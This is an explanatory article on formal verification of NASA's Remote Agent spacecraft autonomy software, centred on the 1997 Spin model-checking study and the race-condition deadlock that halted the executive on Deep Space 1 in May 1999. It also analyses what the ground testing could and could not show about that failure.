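# What Formal Verification of Spacecraft Autonomy Caught and What It Missed

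## What is spacecraft autonomy, and what does it mean to verify it formally?

Spacecraft autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to choose and carry out activities without waiting for instructions from Earth. Most spacecraft have little of it. Engineers on the ground write, check and transmit a list of timed commands, and the onboard computer issues each one at its set time. If something breaks, the spacecraft usually switches to a safe configuration and stays there until engineers work out a fix. Operators of an autonomous spacecraft send goals instead, such as a set of asteroids to photograph over the next week. The onboard software works out the commands, issues them and deals with much of what goes wrong.

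Formal verification uses mathematics to analyze whether a program, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property. It aims to cover everything the program could do, not only what it did in a single test. Since the late 1990s, engineers have applied it to parts of the software that makes spacecraft autonomous.

### Why missions put decisions on board

A radio signal can take 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars (Pecheur, *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*), so a command to correct a fault may arrive 40 minutes after the fault occurs. Sometimes a spacecraft can't communicate with Earth at all. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of the Cassini probe, which had to enter orbit around Saturn without human help because the planet would hide it from Earth. A spacecraft that misses its window for entering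 orbit gets no second chance. Cost is another reason for autonomy, since missions like Cassini needed ground crews of 100 to 300 people, mostly because of the effort it takes to respond to extraordinary situations.

NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Remote Agent to take over some of this work, and in May 1999 the Deep Space 1 probe became the first spacecraft to fly such an agent. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reports that an onboard planner and executive ran the Earth Observing One satellite for over a dozen years, until 2017, and that in spring 2022 JPL was preparing a planner of about 56,000 lines of code for the Perseverance rover on Mars.

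### Planner, executive and diagnosis

Remote Agent divides the work among three programs. The onboard planner turns goals into a timed plan of activities. The executive carries out the plan by issuing commands, monitoring their effects and reacting to failures. The diagnosis system, Livingstone, compares sensor readings with the readings it predicts, infers which component has failed and proposes a repair.

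Much of this software is a general reasoning or execution engine that other missions can reuse. A separate domain model describes the particular spacecraft, including its resources and rules, such as a planning rule that the camera must point at an asteroid while photographing it. This separation matters for verification because an error in the engine can recur on every mission that reuses it, while each new spacecraft needs a new domain model, which can introduce new errors.

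*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) traces one goal through the system. Deep Space 1 navigated by photographing asteroids, and its operators asked only for an hour of navigation work a day. The planner derives from the domain model that this goal requires pictures, and it queries the navigation software for suitable asteroids. It then schedules the picture-taking and everything that depends on. Under the rule that Muscettola and colleagues print for this camera, the camera must be healthy and ready, and the spacecraft must hold a constant orientation for the whole exposure and have enough power in reserve. If the spacecraft is facing the wrong way, the planner inserts a turn. A complete plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on Deep Space 1.

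The executive receives the plan and breaks "take navigation images" into individual snapshots, checking throughout that the camera stays on. When it commands the camera's power switch on, Livingstone uses that command to predict what the switch sensor and the current sensor should read. If the readings disagree with the prediction, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of failures and for the action that would restore power with the least effort, which may be repeating the command or resetting a device. If the plan left enough slack, the picture-taking continues after the repair.

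If every repair fails, Livingstone reports that the camera is unusable. The executive then abandons the rest of the plan, because later activities may also depend on the camera. It puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan for the goals that are still achievable.

### Why testing covers such software poorly

Engineers usually check flight software by scenario testing. They connect the program to a simulated spacecraft, feed it a prepared series of inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. This works tolerably well for conventional software, because operators choose the command sequences and testers can run the same ones. But an autonomous program implicitly contains a response to every combination of goals, faults and timings that might occur. During Deep Space 1's two-day scenario, a fault could force the planner to start afresh at any second, which gives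 172,800 possible starting times. Bernard and colleagues report that the team identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The tests exposed two new bugs, but the team's choice of tests depended on its own understanding of the domain model.

Realistic tests are also slow. The testbeds that most resemble the spacecraft contain spare flight hardware, several projects compete to use them, and they run no faster than the real mission. The Remote Agent team managed ten tests in four weeks on one of these testbeds. Testing a thruster failure during a turn took at least six hours, because the scenario's first turn came six hours in. Ordinary workstations could run a six-day scenario in under an hour, but their simulator reproduced little more than the messages and delays of the other flight software.

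Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited testbeds. The executive runs many tasks on a single processor, and the operating system decides when to switch between them. Glück and Holzmann (2002), in *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification*, stress that testers cannot control the order in which steps from different tasks run, called the interleaving, and often cannot reconstruct it after a failure. A program may therefore pass a test and later fail the same test.

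### How a model checker works

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a property. In a small invented example, two tasks, A and B, each store a picture and then add one to a shared count of stored pictures, which starts at zero. A task adds one in two steps, first reading the count into a private copy and then writing back that copy plus one. Each task must read before it writes, so the tasks' four steps can occur in 4!/(2!·2!) = 6 orders.

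| Order of steps | Final count |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |

Four of the six orders lose a picture. This is a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent tasks run. The four bad orders may be extremely rare on a real processor, because the switch between tasks has to fall in the instant between a read and a write, so thousands of test runs can miss the error. Listing the orders by hand soon becomes impractical, because two tasks of ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and two tasks of twenty steps each have about 138 billion.

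A model checker starts from a description of the program as states and transitions. A state records everything that can affect what happens next. In this example, that is the position each task has reached, any private copy still in use and the shared count. A transition is one step by one task. The engineer adds a property, a precise statement that must hold in every run, in this case "when both tasks have finished, the count is two". Starting from the initial state, the tool follows every possible transition, checks the property in each state it reaches and records visited states so that it doesn't explore them again. The six runs pass through only twelve distinct states. When the tool reaches the state where both tasks have finished and the count is one, it stops and prints an error trace, which lists in order the steps that led there: A reads 0, B reads 0, A writes 1, B writes 1. Glück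 and Holzmann ran a similar example, two tasks incrementing one variable, through Spin, a model checker developed at Bell Labs, and got an eight-line trace.

The usual remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that runs without interference from other tasks. If each task's read and write are in a critical section, the tasks can run in only two orders, and both give a result of two. However, this protection can cause a deadlock, in which tasks wait for one another's locks and none can proceed. A model checker detects a deadlock as a state in which tasks are unfinished but no further step is possible.

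Many properties concern the whole course of a run. Engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, the lecture for their 2007 Turing Award, explain the two basic ones: G, "always", and F, usually read as "eventually". In this notation

G (photographing → pointing at target)

means that whenever the camera is taking a picture, the spacecraft is pointing at the target. It is a safety property: nothing bad ever happens. The formula

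G (fault → F (repaired or replanned))

means that after every fault, a repair or a new plan eventually follows. That is a liveness property: something good does happen. A finite trace suffices to refute the safety property. To refute the liveness property, the tool has to exhibit a run that goes on for ever without a repair or a new plan, which in a finite model means a loop.

The great obstacle is state explosion. If each of *n* tasks can be in *m* states, the whole system may have *mⁿ*, so ten tasks with ten states each give ten billion. Data add to the problem, because a single 32-bit number has over four billion possible values. Some tools skip interleavings that provably lead to the same result, and others represent huge sets of states by compact logical formulas. Software still tends to exceed what they can handle, so engineers also resort to abstraction, leaving out detail to obtain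 a verification model small enough to search. (The verification model describes the program under analysis. The domain model, by contrast, is part of that program.)

Clarke and colleagues state the conditions under which abstraction is rigorous: every state of the original corresponds to a state of the simplified model, the initial states correspond, every transition in the original has a counterpart, and corresponding states agree on the facts mentioned in the property. The simplified model then permits everything the original can do, and perhaps more, so a property of all runs that holds in the simplified model also holds in the original. However, a property can fail in the simplified model and still hold in the original. For example, a model that ignores battery charge might allow the camera to switch on with an empty battery, producing a false alarm. An engineer can expose the false alarm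 by trying to reproduce the trace in the real program.

Hand-made models of real software rarely come with such a guarantee. An engineer who deletes a detail may also delete the behaviour that contained the error. So, as Pecheur points out, engineers can trace a reported error back to the program or to a mistake in the model, but if the search finds nothing, "a doubt persists". Glück and Holzmann add that even an accurate model becomes outdated when programmers change the code and nobody updates the model.

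The engineer must also model whatever surrounds the software. Glück and Holzmann give the example of a telephone exchange. Nobody can predict what a caller will do, but a caller can only lift or lower the receiver, flash the hook or dial a digit, so a model that generates these events in random order covers everything a caller might do. A spacecraft's sensors and switches need to be modeled the same way, and the verification can be no better than the engineer's list of what they might do.

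### Other formal methods, and validation

Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical proof, which an expert builds with a computer's help. A proof can cover systems of unlimited size, whereas a model checker's result for a system of four components does not cover a system of five. But proofs take labour and skill, so Pecheur recommends theorem proving for the engines of autonomous systems, which are stable and reusable, and model checking for their domain models.

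Static analysis automatically checks source code, without running it, for classes of error such as uninitialised variables. It scales to large programs, but its standard checks look for errors common to most software, so they don't catch a plan that points the camera the wrong way. Runtime monitoring checks stated properties while the software runs. It needs no verification model and works on the actual spacecraft, but it covers only the current run and may detect a violation too late to prevent harm.

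All of these methods take the stated properties as given. Pecheur summarizes verification as checking whether software "does things right", and validation as checking whether it "does the right things". Validation checks that the specification and models match the mission's needs and the real world. A planner may satisfy every rule in its domain model and still ruin a picture because the pointing rule is wrong.

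### Four ways a failure can escape

An escape is a defect that reached flight despite the checks made before it. Each stage of formal verification leaves room for one.

In the simplest case, the flaw is in code that nobody analysed. Engineers may prove the two picture-counting tasks correct while another pair of tasks, in a module they did not model, has the same flaw.

Even a thorough analysis can miss a defect if nobody stated the property it violates. A model checker that checks only for deadlock would pass the picture-counting program, since both tasks always finish. No procedure guarantees a complete list of properties, and Clarke and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what completeness means.

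An unfaithful verification model leaves out or misdescribes the relevant behaviour, even though the code and the property are the right ones. If an engineer represents "add one to the count" as a single step, the model has two interleavings and both give two, so the model lacks the race condition that is still in the program.

The last possibility is a false assumption about the spacecraft or its surroundings. Bernard and colleagues describe one in the tests of Remote Agent's planner, which the team caught before launching the experiment. The tests were based on the assumption that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes for a turn, but real turns could take over an hour, long enough to create planning problems that the tests had not covered. A verification model with the same 20-minute limit would have contained the same mistake. This differs from an unfaithful model, which does not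 match the program, because here the model may match the program perfectly while both are wrong about the hardware.

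## What did model checking find in Deep Space 1's executive before flight?

In April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still a prototype, Klaus Havelund, Mike Lowry and John Penix of NASA's Ames Research Center used Spin to search part of the executive for errors. They found five, and the executive's developers considered four of them important. Two years later, an error with the same pattern as one of those four stopped the executive in flight.

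The researchers were trying out a method. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify all of Remote Agent, which the project qualified for flight by testing. *Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft* (Lowry, Havelund and Penix, 1997) described work on model checking both the executive's core services and the task programs that run on them, but the April and May study covered a subset of the core services. Its journal version, *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, followed in 2001.

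### Tasks, locks and the daemon

The executive has three layers. At the bottom, the core services work like a small operating system that runs many tasks at once. Above them are engine modules, including the one that steps through a plan, and at the top are task programs for the particular mission. Erann Gat developed the core services at JPL as an extension of LISP, a programming language long used in AI research. Havelund and Visser, in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend*, compare them to the standard libraries for writing concurrent programs on ordinary computers, with some additions for spacecraft. Every task depends on the core services, so an error in them can affect all tasks.

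A task often needs some condition to hold on the spacecraft while it works. A picture-taking task, for example, needs the camera to be on. When the task starts, it first tries to bring about the conditions it needs and then begins its main work. (Havelund and colleagues call these conditions "properties", a word that also means the statements a model checker verifies.)

Two tasks may need incompatible conditions, as when one tries to turn the camera on and another tries to turn it off. To prevent such conflicts, the executive keeps a lock table. A task must lock a condition before achieving it. Each entry in the table has a yes-or-no field that records whether the task has achieved the condition.

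A separate database lists the conditions that currently hold on the spacecraft. If the lock table has "camera on" as locked and achieved, but the database has the camera off, the condition has broken, and any task that relies on it may fail. Without the "achieved" field, every newly locked condition would look broken until the task had brought it about.

A background program, called a daemon, compares the lock table with the database. It sleeps until one of them changes, then looks for broken conditions, starts a recovery if it finds any, and goes back to sleep. It must also interrupt tasks that depend on a broken condition.

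### From LISP to a model that Spin could search

Spin requires models written in Promela, not LISP. Promela describes a set of processes that share variables and send one another messages. Havelund and Visser recall that the team also considered theorem provers but decided that a proof would take too long for an experiment of a couple of months. The team also wanted to find errors rather than prove the code correct. Spin suited them because Promela looks like a programming language and allows new processes to start during a run, as tasks do in the executive.

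Two researchers spent six weeks turning about 3,000 lines of LISP into about 500 lines of Promela. A large part of the job was understanding the LISP, which had no documentation and used many layers of macros, abbreviations that expand into longer code. The work was also difficult because LISP is a much more powerful language than Promela, which did not even have procedures. This study was one reason Spin's developers added a simple form of them. According to Netlib, the archive that distributed Spin, the programmer names a fragment of Promela, and Spin copies it into every place that calls it.

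The researchers kept the operations on the lock table and dropped most of the rest. Havelund and colleagues liken this to program slicing, a technique that reduces a program to the statements that affect a chosen piece of data. They also restricted the model to a few tasks and conditions to limit state explosion. Their first models were not reduced enough, and Pecheur reports that Spin could not handle them.

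The researchers made all of these simplifications informally. They decided what to leave out before they knew which properties they would check, and for most of the simplifications they offered no proof that an error in the LISP code would also appear in the Promela model.

### The two properties

Ron Keesing and Barney Pell, two of Remote Agent's programmers, explained parts of the executive and suggested properties it should satisfy. The researchers checked two of those properties.

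The first, the release property, is that a task releases all of its locks before it ends. If a task ended with a lock still in the table, other tasks could be kept from ever using the locked device. The researchers wrote this property into the model as an assertion, a test at the end of each task. Spin reports an error if any interleaving reaches that point while the task still holds a lock.

The second, the abort property, is that if a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually ends, either of its own accord or because the daemon aborts it. An assertion cannot express this, because a program contains no point at which "eventually" has run out. The researchers therefore wrote it in temporal logic, as a liveness property:

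G (condition broken → F tasks informed)

where "informed" in practice means terminated. Spin checks such a formula by looking for a run that satisfies its negation:

F (condition broken ∧ G ¬ tasks informed)

In such a run, a condition breaks and the tasks are never informed after that. Spin translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads infinite runs and accepts those that take it through a marked state infinitely often. This automaton starts in its initial state and may move to the marked state whenever a condition is broken. It can remain there only while the tasks are uninformed. Spin steps through the model and the automaton together. If it finds a loop through the marked state, that loop and the path leading to it form an error trace. If it searches everything and finds no such loop, the model satisfies the property.

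The model satisfied neither property.

### The event that the daemon missed

The best-documented error concerns the moment at which the daemon goes back to sleep. An event, meaning a change to the lock table or the database, may occur while the daemon is still busy with its comparison. The programmers had foreseen this. They gave each kind of event a counter that goes up by one whenever such an event occurs. The daemon remembers the sum of the two counters and sleeps only if the sum has not changed. In outline, the Promela version does the following:

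```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database and repair any disagreement
    if the sum of the counters equals the remembered sum:
        sleep until the next event
    otherwise:
        remember the new sum
```

The flaw lies between the test in the third line and the sleep in the fourth. Suppose that a picture-taking task has locked "camera on", that the counters add up to 7 and that 7 is also the remembered sum. Spin's error trace then corresponds to these steps:

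1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database. Both have the camera on.
2. The daemon tests the counters. They still add up to 7, so it decides to sleep.
3. Before it can do so, the camera loses power. The database changes to "camera off", the sum rises to 8, and a signal goes out to wake any program that is waiting for a database event. The daemon is not waiting yet, so the signal has no effect on it.
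4. The daemon resumes where it left off, just after the test, and goes to sleep.

The picture-taking task now continues with the camera off. Any later event would wake the daemon, which would then detect the problem. If no later event occurs, the task is never notified that its condition has broken, which violates the abort property.

This is a race condition, like the one that loses a picture from a shared count. The counters keep the daemon from missing an event that arrives at any other moment.

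| When the event occurs | What the daemon does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| During the comparison, before the test | Sees that the sum has changed and makes another round | Finds the broken condition |
| Between the test and the sleep | Sleeps on the strength of an outdated test | Misses the event |
| During the sleep | Wakes at the signal | Finds the broken condition |

Havelund, Lowry and Penix suggested putting the test and the sleep into one critical section. This rules out the case in the middle row, because an event must then occur either before the test, so the sum has changed, or after the daemon has fallen asleep, so the signal wakes it.

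The critical section has to end exactly when the daemon falls asleep. If it ended earlier, the gap would reopen, and if it lasted through the sleep, no other task could run to wake the daemon. Standard libraries for concurrent programming therefore offer an operation that releases a lock and puts the task to sleep in one indivisible step.

### The lock that outlived its task

The error that violated the release property was also a small gap in otherwise careful code. The daemon can interrupt a task at almost any point, so the programmers had made interrupted tasks release their locks before ending, but they had not protected the release itself from interruption.

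Suppose the picture-taking task has finished and entered the code that releases its lock on "camera on", but the lock is still in the table when the camera fails. The daemon finds that a locked condition no longer holds and interrupts the task that holds the lock. The task ends partway through its cleanup, so the lock remains in the table under the name of a task that no longer exists. A later task that needs the camera off could wait for that lock indefinitely.

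Havelund and colleagues call this error "particularly nasty" because the programmers had protected all the code except the lock release. A programmer reading the code sees the protection and may reasonably conclude that interruptions are handled.

### The remaining errors, and how to count them

Two other code fragments violated the abort property. Havelund and colleagues do not give traces for these, but they class them with the daemon error and the release error as classical concurrency errors.

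The fifth error was an inefficiency, in which some code ran twice when once would have been enough. The daemon's behavior in the published Promela version fits this description. The event that wakes the daemon also makes its stored sum out of date, so the daemon always runs two rounds of comparisons before it sleeps again. Havelund and colleagues do not say whether this is the inefficiency they meant.

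The published counts differ slightly. Havelund and colleagues report five concurrency errors in their paper's abstract, but describe four concurrency errors and one efficiency problem in the body. Havelund and Visser count four errors. The earliest count, in the abstract of an April 1998 technical report reproduced on Netlib, is five errors, "4 of which were important". These figures are compatible if the efficiency problem is not a concurrency error, as its description suggests.

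The accounts disagree more seriously about what kind of mistakes these were. According to the 1998 abstract, the study identified a major design flaw that the programmers had not yet resolved, and Havelund and Visser confirm that one of the four errors revealed it. But *Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, describes the errors as "not really design errors" but programming mistakes, such as forgetting to enclose code in a critical section. That description fits the daemon error, because letting a daemon sleep until something changes is a sound idea, and the mistake is in how two adjacent operations implement it. The release error looks more like a consequence of the design, because it follows from a general rule that the daemon may abort a task at any time, even during cleanup. None of these accounts identifies the error that exposed the design flaw, so linking the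 flaw to the release error is only a guess.

Visser and colleagues argue that analyzing the design alone would have missed the error, because design documents rarely have enough detail to show a missing critical section. They add that Remote Agent's developers built the system through successive prototypes instead of deriving it from a finished design. The researchers therefore had to start from the code.

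### What the study cost

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and checking it took about one more, or more than three person-weeks in total for each of the four important errors. Pecheur gives the modeling effort as about 1.5 work-months, which matches the six calendar weeks and probably does not count both researchers.

Spin's exhaustive searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model. They used 2 to 7 megabytes of memory and took between half a second and 20 seconds. The searches were this small because the researchers had already removed so much by hand.

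Havelund and Visser found it harder to understand and translate the LISP code than to decide what to leave out of the model. They therefore concluded that the experiment might have taken a single day if a tool had translated the code and the programmer had done the verification, with some automated help in simplifying the model. Nobody tried this on the executive in 1997. Pecheur points out that the programmers knew their code far better than the researchers did, but would have struggled to learn Spin and to reduce a model to a size it could search. The Ames group later built an automatic translator to Promela, but for Java programs, because it doubted that LISP had a future at NASA.

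### Would testing have found these errors?

The executive's developers thought the errors would not have been found without model checking, although the reports differ on how sure they were. According to the 1998 abstract, the errors "would probably not have been located otherwise". Havelund and colleagues include the "probably" in the body of their paper but not in their abstract, and Pecheur's summary also omits it. All these accounts of the developers' opinion come from researchers who favoured model checking.

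The daemon error shows why the opinion is plausible. Suppose, using invented but reasonable figures, that the gap between the test and the sleep lasts 10 microseconds, that conditions break at random about once every 100 seconds, and that the daemon passes through the gap 1,000 times in a test run. The chance of a condition breaking in the gap is then one in ten million per passage and about one in ten thousand per run. A thousand such runs would have roughly a 10% chance of triggering the error. The testers would also have to notice it. If another event woke the daemon a moment later, the only symptom would be a task that stopped slightly late.

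Real events are not so random. A fault that testers inject at a fixed point in a scenario might hit the gap every time, or it might miss the gap in every run on the ground and hit it on the spacecraft.

The study came at the beginning of development, and nobody left the four errors in place to see whether testers would find them. The project's tests did find many other bugs, including 100 to 200 over 18 months on its simpler testbeds. The closest thing to a controlled trial was accidental. A later error, which repeated the daemon error's pattern in another part of the executive, got through more than 300 hours of system-level testing before it occurred in flight. That is good evidence for the developers' opinion about the daemon error. The release error is hard to catch by testing for the same reason, since it occurs only if a condition breaks while a lock is briefly released. For the other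 two errors, the only evidence is the developers' opinion.

Reading the code was also an alternative to model checking. The daemon is only about ten lines of LISP, and an experienced reader looking for a gap between a test and a sleep could have found it there. The developers' opinion, as Pecheur reports it, is only about what testing would have missed.

### Why the model could reveal errors but not rule them out

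The researchers showed their findings to the programmer, who confirmed that all four concurrency errors were also in the LISP code. The errors were therefore real, however roughly the researchers had simplified the program.

A search that found nothing would have been weaker evidence, because it would have applied to the LISP code only if the model permitted everything the code could do. The researchers had not shown this, and they had deliberately excluded some of the code's behavior by limiting the number of tasks and conditions. For example, a model with only one condition cannot contain a deadlock in which two tasks each hold one lock and wait for the other's. Spin could search every state of that model and still miss such a deadlock in the real executive. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications may have removed errors in the LISP.

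They also remark on how effective this ad hoc approach was. This is probably partly because the two errors they describe in detail involve very few elements. The daemon error requires only one daemon, one task, one condition and one badly timed event, which all fit in a very small model. But a small model can reveal only errors of this size, so finding these two doesn't show how many errors remained that required more tasks, more locks or some part of the 3,000 lines that the researchers had left out.

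## Why did the same kind of error still stop the software in flight?

The error was in code that programmers wrote after the 1997 study had ended and that nobody had model-checked. The code repeated the daemon's mistake, a test followed by a sleep with no critical section around the two. In May 1999, the error stopped the executive less than a day after Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1.

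### Monday and Tuesday

The experiment had less time than planned. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the project had set aside three weeks from 10 May. On 6 May an anomaly put the spacecraft into its safe configuration, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. With one week left, managers skipped a 12-hour trial and went straight to the two-day scenario. In the skipped trial, the agent would have carried out a plan made on the ground, without using the ion engine.

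At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that Remote Agent was in control. The spacecraft was about 120 million kilometers from Earth, according to both JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, issued the same day, and *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999). The log also gives a round trip of just over 13 minutes for radio signals, which matches that distance at the speed of light. Later accounts give different distances. A NASA award page has "more than 60,000,000 miles", or 96.5 million kilometers. Ron Garret, who developed the executive's core services under his earlier name, Erann Gat, told Bell, in *LISP in Space*, that the distance was 150 million miles and the round trip took an hour, but a signal would cover that distance and back in 27 minutes.

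The first surprise came within minutes, when the planner began backtracking far more than it had in a ground test the day before, on what the team believed was the same problem. The team saw this on a simple ground display that plotted the depth of the search against the number of steps taken. A search without dead ends would have produced a straight diagonal, but this line bent. The planner was backtracking more because the list of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the copy on the ground, which made the problem slightly different. The planner still solved it. Bernard and colleagues count this as an unplanned demonstration of robustness, and admit that their own discomfort resembled the objections of autonomy's critics. The rehearsal had also failed, because the team had tested the planner on the wrong input even though it knew that some problems made the search run out of time.

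The rest of Monday went well. The team simulated a fault that made the camera appear to be stuck on, and the planner produced a new plan that left it on. The spacecraft turned to its asteroids, photographed them, turned again and started its ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the executive had not commanded the engine to stop. It had stopped issuing commands some time earlier that morning, while the engine was thrusting. Everything else looked normal. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which carried JPL's status report, the software still appeared active, and the teams let it run while they analyzed the problem. The spacecraft was healthy and only cruising, so the extra thrust did little harm, but the same failure during entry into orbit could have lost a mission.

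Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, wrote on Wednesday that the engineers sent commands to learn more about the agent's state before doing anything that might change it. The executive had stopped working through its plan but could still handle low-level commands. Garret recalls that the team first asked for a list of the running processes and what each was waiting for, and that one process was waiting for something that should already have happened. At 4:10 p.m. a command from the ground ended the experiment, 29 hours after it had begun. The engine shut down through a back-up command that the agent had issued when it turned the engine on. By late afternoon the team had traced the fault to a missing critical section in the plan execution code.

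### How two tasks came to wait for each other

Havelund and colleagues print the faulty loop with its names removed for confidentiality. Bernard and colleagues describe the culprits as two threads of the executive, while the Ames researchers heard at the time that the failure involved an exchange of signals between a planner process and an executive process. Call them task A and task B. In outline, task A does the following:

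```
repeat forever:
    if event 1's counter equals the remembered count:
        sleep until event 1
    remember event 1's counter
    signal event 2
```

Task B sleeps until event 2 and signals event 1 in its turn, so the two normally alternate. The counter has the same purpose as the daemon's counters in 1997. Suppose that the counter and the remembered count are both 4. The deadlock then takes four steps:

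1. A compares the two numbers, finds them equal and decides to sleep.
2. Before A can do so, the system switches to B. B signals event 1, and the counter rises to 5. A is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
3. B finishes its turn and sleeps until event 2, which only A can signal.
4. A resumes just after its test and sleeps until event 1, which only B can signal.

The coding mistake and its remedy are the same as in the daemon, but the consequence is worse. Any later event could still wake the daemon, whereas A and B depend on each other to wake up. One badly timed switch therefore stops both for good. On Deep Space 1, that kept the rest of the plan from running, including the engine shutdown.

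### Why nobody had looked there

Havelund and colleagues say the first study was not extended to the rest of the executive because it was only a trial of the method and the faulty code did not yet exist. Verification missed the deadlock simply because no one had modeled that code, not because anyone had chosen the wrong property or built a bad model. Spin looks for deadlocks by default, so it would have needed only a model of these two tasks to find the error.

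Still, the pattern and its remedy were known. Both published fragments read an event's counter and then wait for the event. Someone could have searched the source code for every wait to list the places to check, and repeated the search whenever the code grew.

Neither Havelund and colleagues nor Bernard and colleagues report whether anyone did this, whether the daemon itself was repaired before flight, or whether the programmer of the later loop had heard of the daemon error. The project aimed its formal tests at the domain models, and tested the engines and the interfaces between them only as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues defend this as reasonable for code that had been in use for years with many different models, but concede that newer code had no such history and that they could have validated the engines better.

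A late discovery might not have led to a repair anyway. From January 1999 a board of senior project members had to approve every change to the software. It turned down 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten, because every fix required retesting and time was running out. The usual alternative was to leave the bug in and arrange the scenario to avoid it. That works for a bug with a known trigger in the plan, but not for a race condition, which is triggered by chance timing.

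Garret offers a different explanation. He says the executive's programming language was meant to make races impossible as long as programmers used only its own constructs. A programmer he had hired could not get the needed behavior that way and called a lower-level LISP function instead. Garret blames himself for not telling the programmer that this was forbidden. The published fragment gives his account some support because it refers to the event counter with a double colon, which lets a LISP program reach names that another package keeps private, although the notation also works for public names.

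Other parts of Garret's recollection are hard to reconcile with the older documents. He speaks of a formal proof that the language prevented deadlocks, but Havelund and colleagues describe only a search of a simplified model, which found errors. One of those errors was in the daemon, part of the core services that were supposed to protect programmers from this mistake. If Garret is right about the programmer, the project had a rule that was known mainly to its designer. A simple static check could have flagged any call outside the approved set.

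### What 300 hours of testing could show

Nicola Muscettola, one of Remote Agent's developers, says in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth and never seen the bug. That sounds like strong evidence, and we can work out how strong.

Let *p* be the chance of the deadlock in one run, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

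(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 runs, *p* is at most about 0.1%. A project manager might well accept one chance in a thousand for an experiment.

But the bound applies to flight only if a flight is like the test runs, and most of those were not much like it. Bernard and colleagues list the formal tests. About 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases, ran on workstations and exercised the planner by itself. More than 300 others, also repeated for six releases, ran on the simplest testbeds, mostly with a processor about seven times as fast as the one on the spacecraft and with simulators that skipped over idle time. On the testbeds that used the project's official simulators or spare flight hardware, there were 32 runs in all. Havelund and colleagues put the time spent on JPL's flight system testbed at over 300 hours. Each of these records gives a different bound:

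| Record without a deadlock | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| About 3,000 runs of every kind | 0.1% per run |
| 32 formal runs on the more realistic testbeds | 9% per run |
| 300 hours of system-level testing | 1% per hour, or 38% over two days |

The last row assumes that the deadlock is equally likely in every hour. If so, 300 hours without a deadlock could not rule out a greater than one-in-three chance of failure during the planned 48 hours.

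The flight itself is evidence about which row to believe. If it had been one more run like the 3,000 before it, and exactly one of those 3,001 runs was going to fail, the chance that the flight would be the one is 1 in 3,001. The coincidence is much smaller when counted in hours, because the executive stopped within 20 hours of taking control, and 20 hours out of 320 is 1 in 16. It is far easier to believe that the 3,000 runs were a poor guide to the flight than that the team was extraordinarily unlucky.

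The way the software switches between tasks is another reason to believe this. Havelund and colleagues note that the timing of the switches is sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. It also depends on the LISP system's own scheduler, which the team had to alter for flight. Nayak and colleagues explain that the scheduler originally relied on a frequent wake-up call at interrupt level, which went against the design principles of Deep Space 1's flight software. The team replaced it with a less frequent call based on the flight software's timing services. Nayak and colleagues do not break down the test runs by scheduler, so we can't estimate the effect of the change.

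The tests varied the goals, the faults, the timing of the faults and the responses of the flight software, but none deliberately varied the interleaving of threads.

### Flying again with the known error

The team quickly wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, it also designed a new six-hour scenario and tested it with the patch on a medium-fidelity testbed. The original run had met roughly 70% of the experiment's formal objectives. The new scenario was meant to cover the rest, with ion thrusting, three simulated failures and two plans carried out back to back. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch.

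The stated reason for flying without the patch was that it had not been tested enough. This was defensible, since a critical section with its boundaries in the wrong place can freeze a program just as a missing one can. The project also judged a recurrence very unlikely, based on experience with the ground testbeds. That argument was weaker, because the same experience had made Tuesday's failure look very unlikely. One deadlock in about 20 hours of flight suggests, very crudely, a rate of 5% per hour and a chance of about one in four over six hours. A single event can't support a firm estimate, but it gave the project no reason to be confident that the deadlock wouldn't recur. A better argument for going ahead was that a recurrence would have done little harm, because the team had prepared and tested a procedure for achieving most of the objectives even if the executive stopped again.

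The second run began at 7:15 on Friday morning, and the deadlock did not recur. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, recognized that a faulty reading came from the sensor rather than the device it monitored, and switched to another control mode when a thruster seemed to be stuck closed.

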